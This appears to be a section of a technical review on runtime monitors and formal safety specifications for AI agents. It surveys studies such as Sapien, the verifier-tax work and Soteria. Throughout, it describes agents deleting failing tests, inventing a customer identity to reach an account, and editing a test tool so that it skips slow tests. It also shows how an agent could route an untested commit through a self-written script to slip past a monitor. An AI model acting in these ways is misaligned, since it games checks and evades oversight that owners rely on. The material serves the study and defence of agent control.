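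One of these proofs did not cover the requirement that the agent read only documents on an approved list. The specification template had no field for documents. Without access to the code, the model treated each document as a tool, so the rule about permitted tools covered it. When the model had access, it correctly treated documents as distinct from tools and left the record of tool calls empty. The statement "every recorded tool call is on the list" was then true only because no tool calls were recorded. The proof succeeded and all three checks passed, even though the specification did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

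### When the facts are uncertain

The proofs so far treat each fact in a rule as true or false. But a rule against emailing confidential text often relies on a classifier, which may give only a probability, such as 45 percent, that a text is confidential. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that works with such probabilities.

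Converting each probability into yes or no at some threshold loses information. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to send an outside service a request that depends on two earlier messages. A classifier gives the first a 45 percent chance of being confidential and the second 25 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, a monitor would treat both as not confidential and allow the request. But the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59 percent if the two are independent, and could be anywhere between 45 and 70 percent depending on how they are related.

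Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate the worst case. In a second example, an agent uses a tool to redact sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A has a 90 percent chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20 percent chance, and the redaction tool fails 10 percent of the time. The merged file is sensitive if B was sensitive, or if A was sensitive and the redaction failed.

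If all three facts are independent, the calculation is:

- Sensitive data from A survives: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- The merged file is sensitive: 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive, so sensitive data from A survives with probability 0.1. This never happens when B is also sensitive, so the 0.2 probability that B is sensitive adds to it, for a total risk of 0.3. A monitor that blocks anything with a risk of 30 percent or more would block this email, but it would allow the email if it assumed these events were independent.

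The gap can be much larger than this. Suppose an agent runs the same redaction tool on the same file twice, and each run has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures were independent, both runs would fail 1 percent of the time. But a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the real figure may be close to 10 percent.

To find the exact worst case, a program has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They prove that its result is never below the true worst case, so the monitor blocks every action that the exact calculation would block, and possibly others. On sets of terminal tasks for agents, they report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier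 methods.

The guarantee depends on its input probabilities. For a redaction tool, an engineer runs trials on representative texts and calculates an upper limit for the failure rate. A tool that never failed in 100 trials, for instance, still gets a limit of about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. The paper assumes, without testing, that an attacker can't influence how often the tools fail. Self-modification can also change the failure rate, even without an attacker. If the agent has learned to write in abbreviations, a redaction tool tested on ordinary prose may miss much more than the limit allows.

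### Models learned from past runs

ProbGuard predicts the agent's own behavior using a Markov model learned from records of earlier runs. The model is a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, assuming that the next state depends only on the current one. While the agent runs, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state and intervenes if this exceeds a threshold. It can therefore act several steps before a violation.

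Suppose the records of the coding agent from March show the following. After an edit, the tests pass 80 percent of the time and the agent commits, which ends the task. Otherwise they fail, and the agent makes another edit 95 percent of the time and deletes the failing test 5 percent of the time. Deleting a test is the unsafe state. Let *y* be the probability that an agent whose tests have just failed will eventually delete one. It may do so immediately, or it may make another edit, fail again and be back where it started:

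*y* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × *y*

This gives *y* ≈ 0.06. If the threshold is 20 percent, the monitor does not intervene.

By April, the agent has noted that deleting tests is quick, and it now does so after 60 percent of failures. The true value of *y* has risen to about 0.65, but the monitor still calculates 0.06 because its model describes the March agent. More records from March would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. The owner can train a new model on records from April, but only after the agent has produced enough of them, and by then it will have deleted many tests. The proof for PocketFlow avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about which actions the agent is likely to choose. It could guarantee that the agent never calls a delete tool that isn't on the list, but it could not show that the agent had become more likely to try.

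## Who writes the specification, and how often is it wrong?

The proofs and comparisons described so far start from rules that somebody has already written. If a rule doesn't express what its writer meant, a correct monitor will enforce the wrong rule every time. The writer may be a safety engineer, the person who uses the agent, or a language model, and researchers have some evidence on each.

### Experts

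Doshi and colleagues, who proposed labels for data and tools, also describe how an engineer can work out which rules an agent needs. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields. STPA looks for harm that arises when parts interact, even if each part works as intended. For their calendar agent, the steps are:

1. List the people the agent affects. These are the user and the other people invited to the user's events.
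2. Write down what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the others value timely news of changes.
3. Turn each value into a loss, such as a leak of private information or late news.
4. Find out what the agent could do to cause each loss. It could, for example, mention a medical appointment in an email to colleagues.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
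6. Turn each requirement into a formal specification.

The fifth step produces two requirements. Emails about an event may contain only its essential details, without private information such as the user's reasons for a change, unless the user has authorised it. The agent must also promptly notify the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

In the sixth step, the first requirement becomes a rule about data flow. An event's details must be kept from anyone who is not attending, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that must be kept from its recipient. The second requirement becomes a rule about order. One email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

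This last step has changed the meaning slightly, because "promptly" has become "directly". Suppose the agent must move two meetings to resolve a clash, and the same people attend both. A human assistant might move both and then send one message. The original requirement allows this, but the formal rule makes the agent email the attendees after the first move.

STPA makes engineers consider people they might otherwise forget, but it can't identify a loss that nobody thinks of. Doshi and colleagues recommend it for agents with a narrow task, because they consider it hard to state precise requirements for a general-purpose agent. Their calendar agent has three tools, but if an agent keeps adding tools, someone has to repeat the analysis. They have not tested whether engineers who follow these steps write better rules than engineers who don't.

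### Users

An engineer can't know whether a particular user would mind the agent spending $12 on travel insurance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests whether people without a software background can protect themselves by writing their own rules.

In August 2026, 113 people in the United States supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

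One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the participant. The third group first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

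| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval, average | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules, average | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. After Yan adjusted for the particular actions and their order, that group blocked 20 percentage points less than the first group and 14.5 points less than the second. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

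Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision for later. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

The study can't show why this group approved so much more. Part of the gap in the table's last row could come from selection, since participants who had chosen "never" were not asked. But the row for blocked overreach includes everything the "never" rules blocked, and the group still did worst there. Its members also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had said beforehand the assistant should never do.

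Participants had some reason to choose "ask". A "never" rule on private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones, but participants couldn't know that when they set the rule. For spending, "never" would have blocked the requested airport ride along with the lounge pass. Narrower rules, such as a price limit, might have led more people to commit to a firm rule instead of choosing "ask".

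The stakes were hypothetical, so participants may have approved purchases they would refuse with their own money. Yan also decided what counted as overreach, and included a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of the 34 people in the first group, 30 approved that call, so they may simply have wanted it. Yan later added participants to the rules group without random assignment, but found a similar result among those assigned at random.

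Even a "never" rule needs a way to determine which tools it covers. Yan separately built a classifier, using Claude Sonnet 5, that assigns tools to categories based on their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the tools outside it. The participants' results don't include these errors because Yan set the categories of all 18 actions by hand.

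### Models

A model can write rules much faster than an engineer. In early 2025, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write rules for AgentSpec. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, three example rules with their Python functions, and, for the programming agent and the household robot, a tenth of the dangerous cases. They tested its rules on the remaining cases.

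The rules caught 87.26 percent of the risky code. For the robot, the paper's abstract reports a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. Precision is normally the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous cases that the rules flag. But elsewhere the paper describes the 95.56 percent as the share of risky cases in which the rules intervened, which would be recall. Stopping 215 of the 225 unseen cases would give this figure. So it is unclear whether the rules missed about 4 percent of the dangerous cases or about 29 percent.

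For the driving tests, o1 wrote rules without any example cases. Its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules had succeeded in all eight. In two of the failures, o1's rule did not specify the right response to a traffic light. In the third, the law required the car to stay below 30 km/h in fog or rain, but o1's rule applied this limit only in the fast lane.

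Other rules had similar defects. One meant to protect critical configuration files recognised only the files named in the examples. Another, meant to keep unsuitable objects off the stove, missed a kettle filled with wine. Some rules were too strict. Asked to prevent dangerous pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Its rule for avoiding collisions made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the following distance.

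An owner will probably discover the ban on pouring when someone first wants a plant watered. The speed limit is more dangerous because it causes no complaints. It looks right on a quick read, and the car drives normally until it enters another lane in fog.

### Valid in form, wrong in meaning

The speed rule was valid in AgentSpec but did not match the meaning of the law. In the most widely repeated measurement of this problem, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept their meaning. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) and cover two models from that year. Dantas and colleagues cite them in their 2026 review as evidence that writing specifications is the bottleneck for safe agents.

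The language is PDDL, which is used to describe the objects in a situation, its starting state and the goal, so that a planning program can find the steps. Zuo and colleagues wrote descriptions of puzzles in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles, and asked models to translate them into PDDL. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 percent had valid syntax and 94.4 percent could be solved, but only 24.8 percent described the right puzzle. The 34.2 percent is the figure for Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, after further training on examples of the task.

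A translation can be solvable and still be wrong. Suppose block b2 stands on block b3 and the user wants the stack turned upside down. The correct goal has b3 on b2. If the model writes "b2 on b3", the syntax is valid and the planner immediately reports success, because the blocks are already stacked that way. Zuo and colleagues therefore compared each translation with a correct one. Their program turns both into networks of objects and facts, fills in any facts that the goal implies, and checks whether the networks match apart from the objects' names.

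The same can happen with the coding agent's rule. A user writes, "Run the tests before committing", and a model translates it as:

¬commit W pass

This formula is valid, but it expresses only the first half of the commit rule in temporal logic. It requires a passing test run before the first commit, but not another one after later edits. If the agent edits a file, passes the tests, commits, edits the file again and commits again, the second commit contains untested code, yet the formula holds. A program that checks this trace against the formula will correctly report no violation, and the owner may wrongly conclude that the agent tests everything it commits.

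The owner can catch this mistake by testing the formula on a few short traces with known answers, including one with a second edit. This takes much less skill than reading temporal logic, but it only catches errors that change the result on those traces.

The planning figures are weak evidence about how well current models write safety rules, because they come from toy puzzles and models more than two years old. Many of GPT-4o's errors also had little to do with misunderstanding the user. The models often added object types that the given version of the puzzle did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions.

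Newer results leave the question open. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.3 percent when judging whether plans conformed to a specification, but nobody had checked whether the formal models it wrote along the way had the intended meaning. In temporal logic, the leading models in their review produced valid formulas more than 90 percent of the time, yet no study showed a rate of errors in meaning below 10 percent across open-ended tasks.

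### A new specification for every task

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to translate every request into a specification. It is designed for general-purpose assistants, which should be able to send money when the user wants to refund someone, but not when the user wants a summary of the inbox. A fixed set of rules would have to either permit or forbid payments in both cases.

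Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the documentation of the tools, and writes rules for that task alone. Suppose the user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". In the style of Sapien, the rule could be:

```
list_transactions@t . send_money(
  recipient=PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
  amount=PREDICATE(received_last_week)
)
```

The dot means "followed by", and "@t" stores the list of transactions under the name t. The two predicates are Python functions that compare the proposed recipient and amount with that list. The agent must therefore look up the transactions first, and may then make one payment to someone who appears in them.

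This rule also shows how a specification could contain an error. Suppose Alice sent $20 last week and Bob sent $500. Each function checks only one argument, so the rule would permit a payment of $500 to Alice.

The model that writes the rules never reads emails or web pages, so an instruction planted there can't influence it. The monitor uses such data when it applies the rules, but the data can't change them. One partial exception is a request like "complete the items on my to-do list", for which Sapien leaves a gap in the rules and fills it after the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can add an item to the list could presumably widen what the agent may do.

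Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models and report that it reduced the number of tasks agents completed by at most a few percent. To test security, they assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and checked, for each attack, whether the rules permitted any sequence of tool calls that would carry it out. The rules excluded 93 to 95 percent of the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests. In Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they excluded 62 to 85 percent, about twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools did.

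The attacker in this threat model may even have changed the agent's memory or weights, so the results should also apply to an agent that has changed them itself. But Tiffany and colleagues assume that the tools do what their documentation says and that nothing bypasses the monitor. An agent that rewrites its own tools or harness can break both assumptions.

Tiffany and colleagues present it as an advantage that no human has to write or check the rules. This makes the approach practical for thousands of different requests, but it also means nobody is likely to find a mistake like the one about Alice before the agent acts. A vague request also leads to loose rules, which they acknowledge may permit harmful calls.

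### The rules people have already written

Many software projects already have rules for agents, in files such as CLAUDE.md. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how many of these rules a monitor could enforce. In May 2026 they collected the instruction files of 64 popular projects, most of which build AI agents, and split them into 2,116 statements. Models did the splitting and labelling, and people checked a sample of 100.

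About 64 percent of the statements, or 1,361, were rules that require, forbid or restrict something. The rest described the project. Zheng and colleagues then asked what a monitor would have to observe to apply each rule, and what it would have to know besides the rule's text. These are some of their examples:

| Rule | What the monitor has to observe | What else it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| "Always explain your reasoning before changes." | The agent's reasoning, which leaves no trace in the system | Not assessed |
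| "Prefer const over let." | The contents of a file | Nothing |
| "Never push to main directly." | A single action | Nothing |
| "Run the full test suite before committing." | The order of several actions | Which command runs the tests |
| "Do not update dependencies without approval." | A single action | Whether the user has approved |

A system could in principle observe compliance with 83 percent of the rules. That total consists of 38 percent that would require inspecting the contents of files, 29 percent that concern a single action, such as running a command, and 16 percent that concern the order of actions or the flow of data. The remaining 17 percent concern only how the agent thinks or writes, such as the rule about explaining one's reasoning.

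Far fewer rules are ready to enforce. Only 26.4 percent of the 1,127 observable rules, or about 300, name every command, path or pattern the monitor needs. These make up 22 percent of all rules. Another 64.2 percent of the observable rules require knowledge of the project, and 9.4 percent depend on the current task. Rules about order and data flow need such context most often, in 95 percent of cases.

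Even the 26.4 percent may be optimistic, since it includes "Never push to main directly", which leaves out Git's other name for that branch.

Someone therefore has to fill in the missing details for most rules. Zheng and colleagues argue that the agent should do this, because it has already read the project and knows which command runs the tests. But this lets the agent decide what its own rules mean, and an agent that has learned to take shortcuts might name a test command that skips the difficult tests. Zheng and colleagues claim safety guarantees only for rules loaded before the agent starts, which the agent cannot weaken. They regard the rules it writes for itself as a way to help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes.

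### Leaving the rules in plain language

Another option is to leave the rules untranslated. Google offers this in a preview on its Gemini platform, according to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*. A company's lawyers or compliance staff write rules in ordinary sentences. Before each tool call, a language model outside the agent compares the call with these rules and with the user's request. If the call fails either test, the system replaces it with a refusal.

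Google's example is a finance team's agent with access to files and email. One rule lets the agent send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses, however urgent the request and however senior the person making it. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When a document contains hidden text telling the agent to delete some drafts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

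This covers much more than a formal rule about tool calls can. The judge can recognise unreleased results in a paraphrase, and it can often work out from the conversation what "without approval" means. It might even apply some of the rules that Zheng and colleagues classed as unobservable, if the relevant text accompanies a tool call.

The drawback is that the same call may pass on one occasion and fail on another. Google warns of this and advises customers to observe the verdicts in a trial mode before enforcing them. An SMT solver can't compare two versions of such rules or prove that they never permit a certain action. The judge also does not evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece as it writes them. Help Net Security's report gives no error rates, so it is hard to say whether the judge makes fewer mistakes than a model that translates the rules into a formal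 language.

The judge also depends on material that a self-modifying agent might change. In the finance example, it needs the announcement date, and Google tells customers to put such facts in the agent's own instructions. If the agent can edit those instructions and records the wrong date, the judge may allow the results to be released early even though it applies the rule exactly as written.

A company can combine the two approaches. Sapien lets a rule call a model to answer a yes-or-no question about particular values, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. In the finance example, an ordinary rule could allow email within the company and call the model to check for unreleased results only when an address is outside it. A wrong answer could then affect only email to outsiders, by leaking results or blocking a legitimate message.

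## Does blocking forbidden actions produce safely completed tasks?

A company that puts a monitor on its customer service agent wants no forbidden actions, and it also wants customers to get what they are entitled to. The share of forbidden actions that the monitor blocks says nothing about the second aim. The safe success rate covers both. It is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without a single violation:

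safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly with no violation) / (all tasks)

Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks and makes two forbidden requests in each. The monitor blocks 188 of the 200, or 94 percent. The other 12 take effect, each in a different task. The tasks might end like this:

| | Completed | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | 4 | 84 |
| At least one violation | 9 | 3 |

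In the 84 tasks at the top right, the monitor blocked the forbidden actions, and the agent then gave up or looped without making progress. The agent completed 13 percent of its tasks, but its safe success rate was only 4 percent.

A high blocking rate is even less reassuring when an agent can try repeatedly. If the monitor has a 94 percent chance of blocking each forbidden attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 54 percent chance (0.94¹⁰) of blocking ten in a row. The agent therefore has about a 46 percent chance of getting at least one through.

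Real attempts are rarely independent. A deterministic monitor returns the same result for the same request in the same situation, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a blocked request. But if the agent varies its request until it finds a gap in the rules, the gap will still be there next time. An agent that keeps notes could use it on the first attempt in its next task.

### The verifier-tax study

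The best-known evidence that blocking may not be enough comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They used τ-bench, the customer service tasks on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared three set-ups:

1. The model's tool calls run immediately.
2. The same model plays three roles in turn. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the tool call, and a verifier approves or rejects it.
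3. The roles are the same, but the verifier's prompt also contains the company's rules.

When the verifier rejects a call, the actor receives the reason and can try again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal runs anyway, which happened in only 28 runs. The verifier is a language model that reads rules in plain language, not a program that evaluates a specification, and it is the same small model as the actor.

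A script then searched the logs of all 2,970 runs for three kinds of violations: acting before checking the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's consent, and using invented data. The table compares the first and third set-ups.

| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
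|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The widely quoted figure of 94 percent comes from the shop tasks, where the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals, but at most 0.6 percent of the tasks ended in safe success. Sah and colleagues call this the safety-capability gap. Set-ups with a verifier also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, and they call this increase the "verifier tax". Later writers, including Dantas and colleagues, use "verifier tax" to mean the safety-capability gap.

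The safe success rate was already close to zero without a verifier. Adding one raised the rate slightly in three rows of the table and left it unchanged in the fourth, so the table does not show that blocking lowers the rate.

It is also unclear how much blocking an action hurt task completion. Sah and colleagues report that after nearly 85 percent of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and looped or stalled. But these models failed most of their tasks anyway. In the set-ups with a verifier, agents completed 21.3 percent of the tasks in which they met neither a rejection nor a tool error, and 18.7 percent of those in which they met only a rejection. In a separate experiment on the shop tasks, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased the success rate by two percentage points, and raising it further brought no improvement.

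### Invented customers

Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop tasks involved invented data. In one run, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal details. The agent searched for a customer called John Doe with the postcode 12345, gained access to an account, and completed the task. The benchmark counted this as a success because the database ended up in the right state.

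With the verifier in place, about 97 percent of this model's successful shop runs still contained a violation, which is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94 percent. If each forbidden proposal had an independent 6 percent chance of getting through, a run would need more than 50 of them to have a 97 percent chance of a violation, but each run was limited to 45 proposals of any kind.

One possible explanation is that the verifier's prompt requires it to approve tools that search for a customer's identity, since the agent needs them to identify anyone. In the John Doe run, the agent entered its invented details into one of these tools. The verifier may therefore have caught most violations of other kinds but let the most common kind through.

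Dantas and colleagues describe the agents as inventing identities to get round a block, but Sah and colleagues do not demonstrate this. The John Doe run had no verifier, so nothing was blocking the model. A more cautious reading is that the model took the easiest route, whether or not anything was checking it.

Sah and colleagues propose checking in code that every identifier in a tool call appeared in an earlier tool result. A specification can express this data-flow rule. But a customer's name and postcode normally come from the customer, so a monitor would also need access to the conversation to detect that the name John Doe was invented.

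### How strong is the evidence?

In their 2026 review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues rated the main claims in this field with GRADE, a method from medicine for judging how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. Its levels are High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Each claim started at High and dropped one level for each of these problems:

- **Study limitations:** for example, no released code, or no measure of how much results vary between runs.
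- **Inconsistency:** independent studies disagree.
- **Indirectness:** the tests took place in a narrow or simulated setting.
- **Imprecision:** there is only one study, or too few tasks.

Seven of the nine claims were rated Very Low because of study limitations, indirectness and imprecision. Most of these seven rest on a single study. They include the verifier-tax claim and the claim that monitors such as AgentSpec and Agent-C achieve 100 percent conformance in closed domains. The other two claims were rated Moderate: that none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent on a safety benchmark of 2,000 cases, and that models usually write temporal logic with valid syntax.

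A rating of Very Low means that better studies would probably produce substantially different figures, though the claim may still be true. The ratings are generous in one respect, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low.

Dantas and colleagues state the verifier tax claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), but the rate did not fall in any setting of the study they cite for it. The rating does not reflect this problem.

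The review reports weaknesses in its own methods. One person selected the studies. When three of its authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the original 38 studies, along with ten eligible ones that the first search should have found.

### When a refusal is the right outcome

Blocking can raise the success rate when the correct response to a request is to refuse it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Some of the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, so the agent can cancel a reservation even when the company's rules forbid it. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, left the database in the wrong state without any error message in 78 percent of its failures.

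They added four short Python checks that read the database before each change and reject forbidden ones with a reason. The model's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and repeating the test with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which blocks cancellations of ineligible reservations and was right all 161 times it intervened. Another check was right only 5 percent of the time. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but they did not repeat that test.

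These are ordinary success rates, since Reddy and colleagues judged only the final state of the database. The checks added little in τ²-bench's shop tasks, where the tools already block forbidden changes.

Such checks also can't correct an action that is permitted but wrong. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) applied a set of airline rules to recorded runs. The rules would have intervened in 24 of 100 runs by a large Qwen model, all of which had failed, but in only 7 of 200 runs by a smaller one. The smaller model's mistakes were mostly in the details, such as the wrong flight or passenger in a change the customer was entitled to make.

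### Explaining the refusal

When a customer is entitled to what they request but the agent's action is blocked, the agent has to find a permitted way to complete the request. Dantas and colleagues offer an untested hypothesis for why this may be difficult. A model may have met few refusals in training, so a block puts it in an unfamiliar situation. It then makes more mistakes, which lead to even less familiar situations. In the theory of imitation learning, mistakes that compound this way can grow with the square of the number of steps rather than linearly.

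Explaining why an action was blocked can help the agent complete the task safely. For example, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* can return a message saying that an email would leak sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, and that the agent should not email external addresses. In one run by Sah and colleagues, an agent tried to change a flight before checking the customer's identity. The verifier's feedback identified the missing step, and the agent asked for identification and completed the task safely.

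Adding feedback to refusals has a modest measured benefit. *LEANGUARD* (2026) compares refusals with and without feedback, using five models. With feedback, agents met the missing requirement and successfully reissued the call for 9.1 percent of refused actions, up from 5.5 percent. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Task success rose from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Not every unrecovered refusal is a failure, because some refused actions should not happen in any form.

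A refusal message that says only "denied" seems to do very little to help agents complete the user's task. In 70 attack cases in *MetaPermit* (2026), agents completed the task after 32.5 percent of such refusals and after 34.9 percent of refusals with no message. The paper reports better recovery when the message states which condition failed.

### Soteria

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, go further and prepare a permitted route before the agent acts. For each area of business, a language model drafts formal rules and tool contracts, and people correct them. The agent then writes a plan as a set of states connected by transitions, each of which may call a tool and may have a condition attached. Before any tool runs, the verifier Dafny checks three things:

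1. Every tool call satisfies the tool's precondition.
2. The plan can't get stuck.
3. Every path through the plan obeys all the rules.

The second check is the one that matters most for recovery. At a state *s*, let Σ(*s*) describe everything that could be true when the plan gets there, and let *g*₁ to *g*ₙ be the conditions on the ways out. Dafny must prove:

Σ(*s*) ⇒ (*g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ)

In other words, the plan always has at least one way forward. Suppose the coding agent plans to edit a file, run the tests, and commit if they pass. This plan obeys the commit rule, but it fails the second check because it has no way forward if the tests fail. Adding a step that reports the failure fixes the plan.

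When a check fails, the planner receives a diagnosis and can try again up to eight times. If the plan still doesn't pass, Soteria uses the best partly verified version. The agent sees the plan as a list of steps that shrinks as results come in. In the normal mode, the agent may depart from the plan, but a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. After a block, the agent can return to the list to find a permitted next step.

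He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon. They compared it with no monitor, AgentSpec, a system of contracts checked at run time, and a language model that judges each call. The table gives the safe success rate of the best alternative, then Soteria's.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
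| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

With Soteria, no run broke any rule. On Toolathlon, however, the two Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a monitor. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6 percent of tasks with Soteria and 30.2 percent without a monitor, though most of the unmonitored completions involved violations.

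Planning also costs money, because the agent writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without a monitor. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria was cheaper, at $0.43 compared with $0.97.

It is harder to say how much the plan helps after a block. He et al. added the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash, an unverified plan gave a safe success rate of 32 percent. Verification left the rate at 32, reusable sub-plans raised it to 38, and the monitor raised it to 62. With GPT-5.4-mini, the corresponding rates were 44, 46, 50 and 60 percent. The monitor made the largest difference for both models, but they never ran it without a plan, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having a plan from that of blocking alone.

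### Do these results answer the verifier-tax study?

Soteria and Agent-C answer part of this question. Soteria shows that an agent can complete most of its airline tasks under a strict monitor. On the original τ-bench, Agent-C roughly doubled the rate at which Qwen3-32B, a model not much larger than GPT-OSS-20B, completed tasks without a violation. Both systems enforce formal rules with a program, whereas Sah and colleagues relied on a small model's judgement. The near-zero rates that Sah and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence against declarative specifications.

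But Soteria's test was easier, partly because its models were more capable. Even without a monitor, they safely completed between 28 and 52 percent of the airline tasks, although these figures come from a revised benchmark and a different way of counting violations.

The studies also differ in how they made that count. Sah et al. used a script that looked for invented data their verifier had been instructed to allow. Soteria's score, like Agent-C's, depends on the formulas its own monitor enforces. He et al. also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

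Soteria has rules about where data comes from, such as one that requires a refund amount to depend on an earlier lookup of the reservation. But its rules refer only to tool calls and their results, so they could not establish whether the name in a customer search came from the customer or the model. An agent that found John Doe's account by inventing his name could satisfy every later rule about using data from that account. A closer test would run Soteria on the original tasks with GPT-OSS-20B and separately audit the runs for invented identities.

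## What happens when the agent writes or alters its own tools?

Soteria, Agent-C and the other systems in these tests ran with a fixed set of tools, and their rules refer to those tools by name. A self-modifying agent can add a tool that no rule names, or change what an existing tool does while keeping its name.

Suppose the coding agent in the running example often formats its code, writes a commit message and commits. To save time, it stores these steps in a script called finish.sh. The next time it completes a change, it asks the shell to run the script. The monitor's automaton responds to edits, passing test runs and commits, but not to a request to run finish.sh, so the monitor allows it. The script then commits untested code. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rule. Zheng and colleagues cite a commit inside a script the agent wrote earlier as a case that monitors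 of tool calls miss.

### Why the rule no longer applies

The script defeats complete mediation because the monitor checked only the request to start the script, not the commit. The rule is also written in the wrong terms, since it refers to requests called "commit" while the owner cares about new entries in the project's history, however they get there.

If the agent alters an existing tool, the specification's vocabulary can fail even when the monitor mediates every call, because the tool's name may no longer describe what it does. For example, if the agent edits "run_tests" to leave out the slow tests, every call still reaches the monitor under the same name, and the automaton moves to "tested" even though the run tested very little.

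Default deny blocks new tools that the agent registers with a gateway, but not finish.sh, which the agent runs through a tool the specification already permits. An owner who lets an agent run programs it has written has, in effect, permitted whatever those programs do. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) inventoried one coding agent's tools from inside a session and considered ten kinds of effect. Removing every tool named for an effect left five of the ten reachable through the shell. The finding comes from an independent preprint and covers only one agent, but it is expected of a general-purpose shell.

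Kaptein and colleagues list violations hidden inside a generated script as an open problem, under the name "generated-code completeness".

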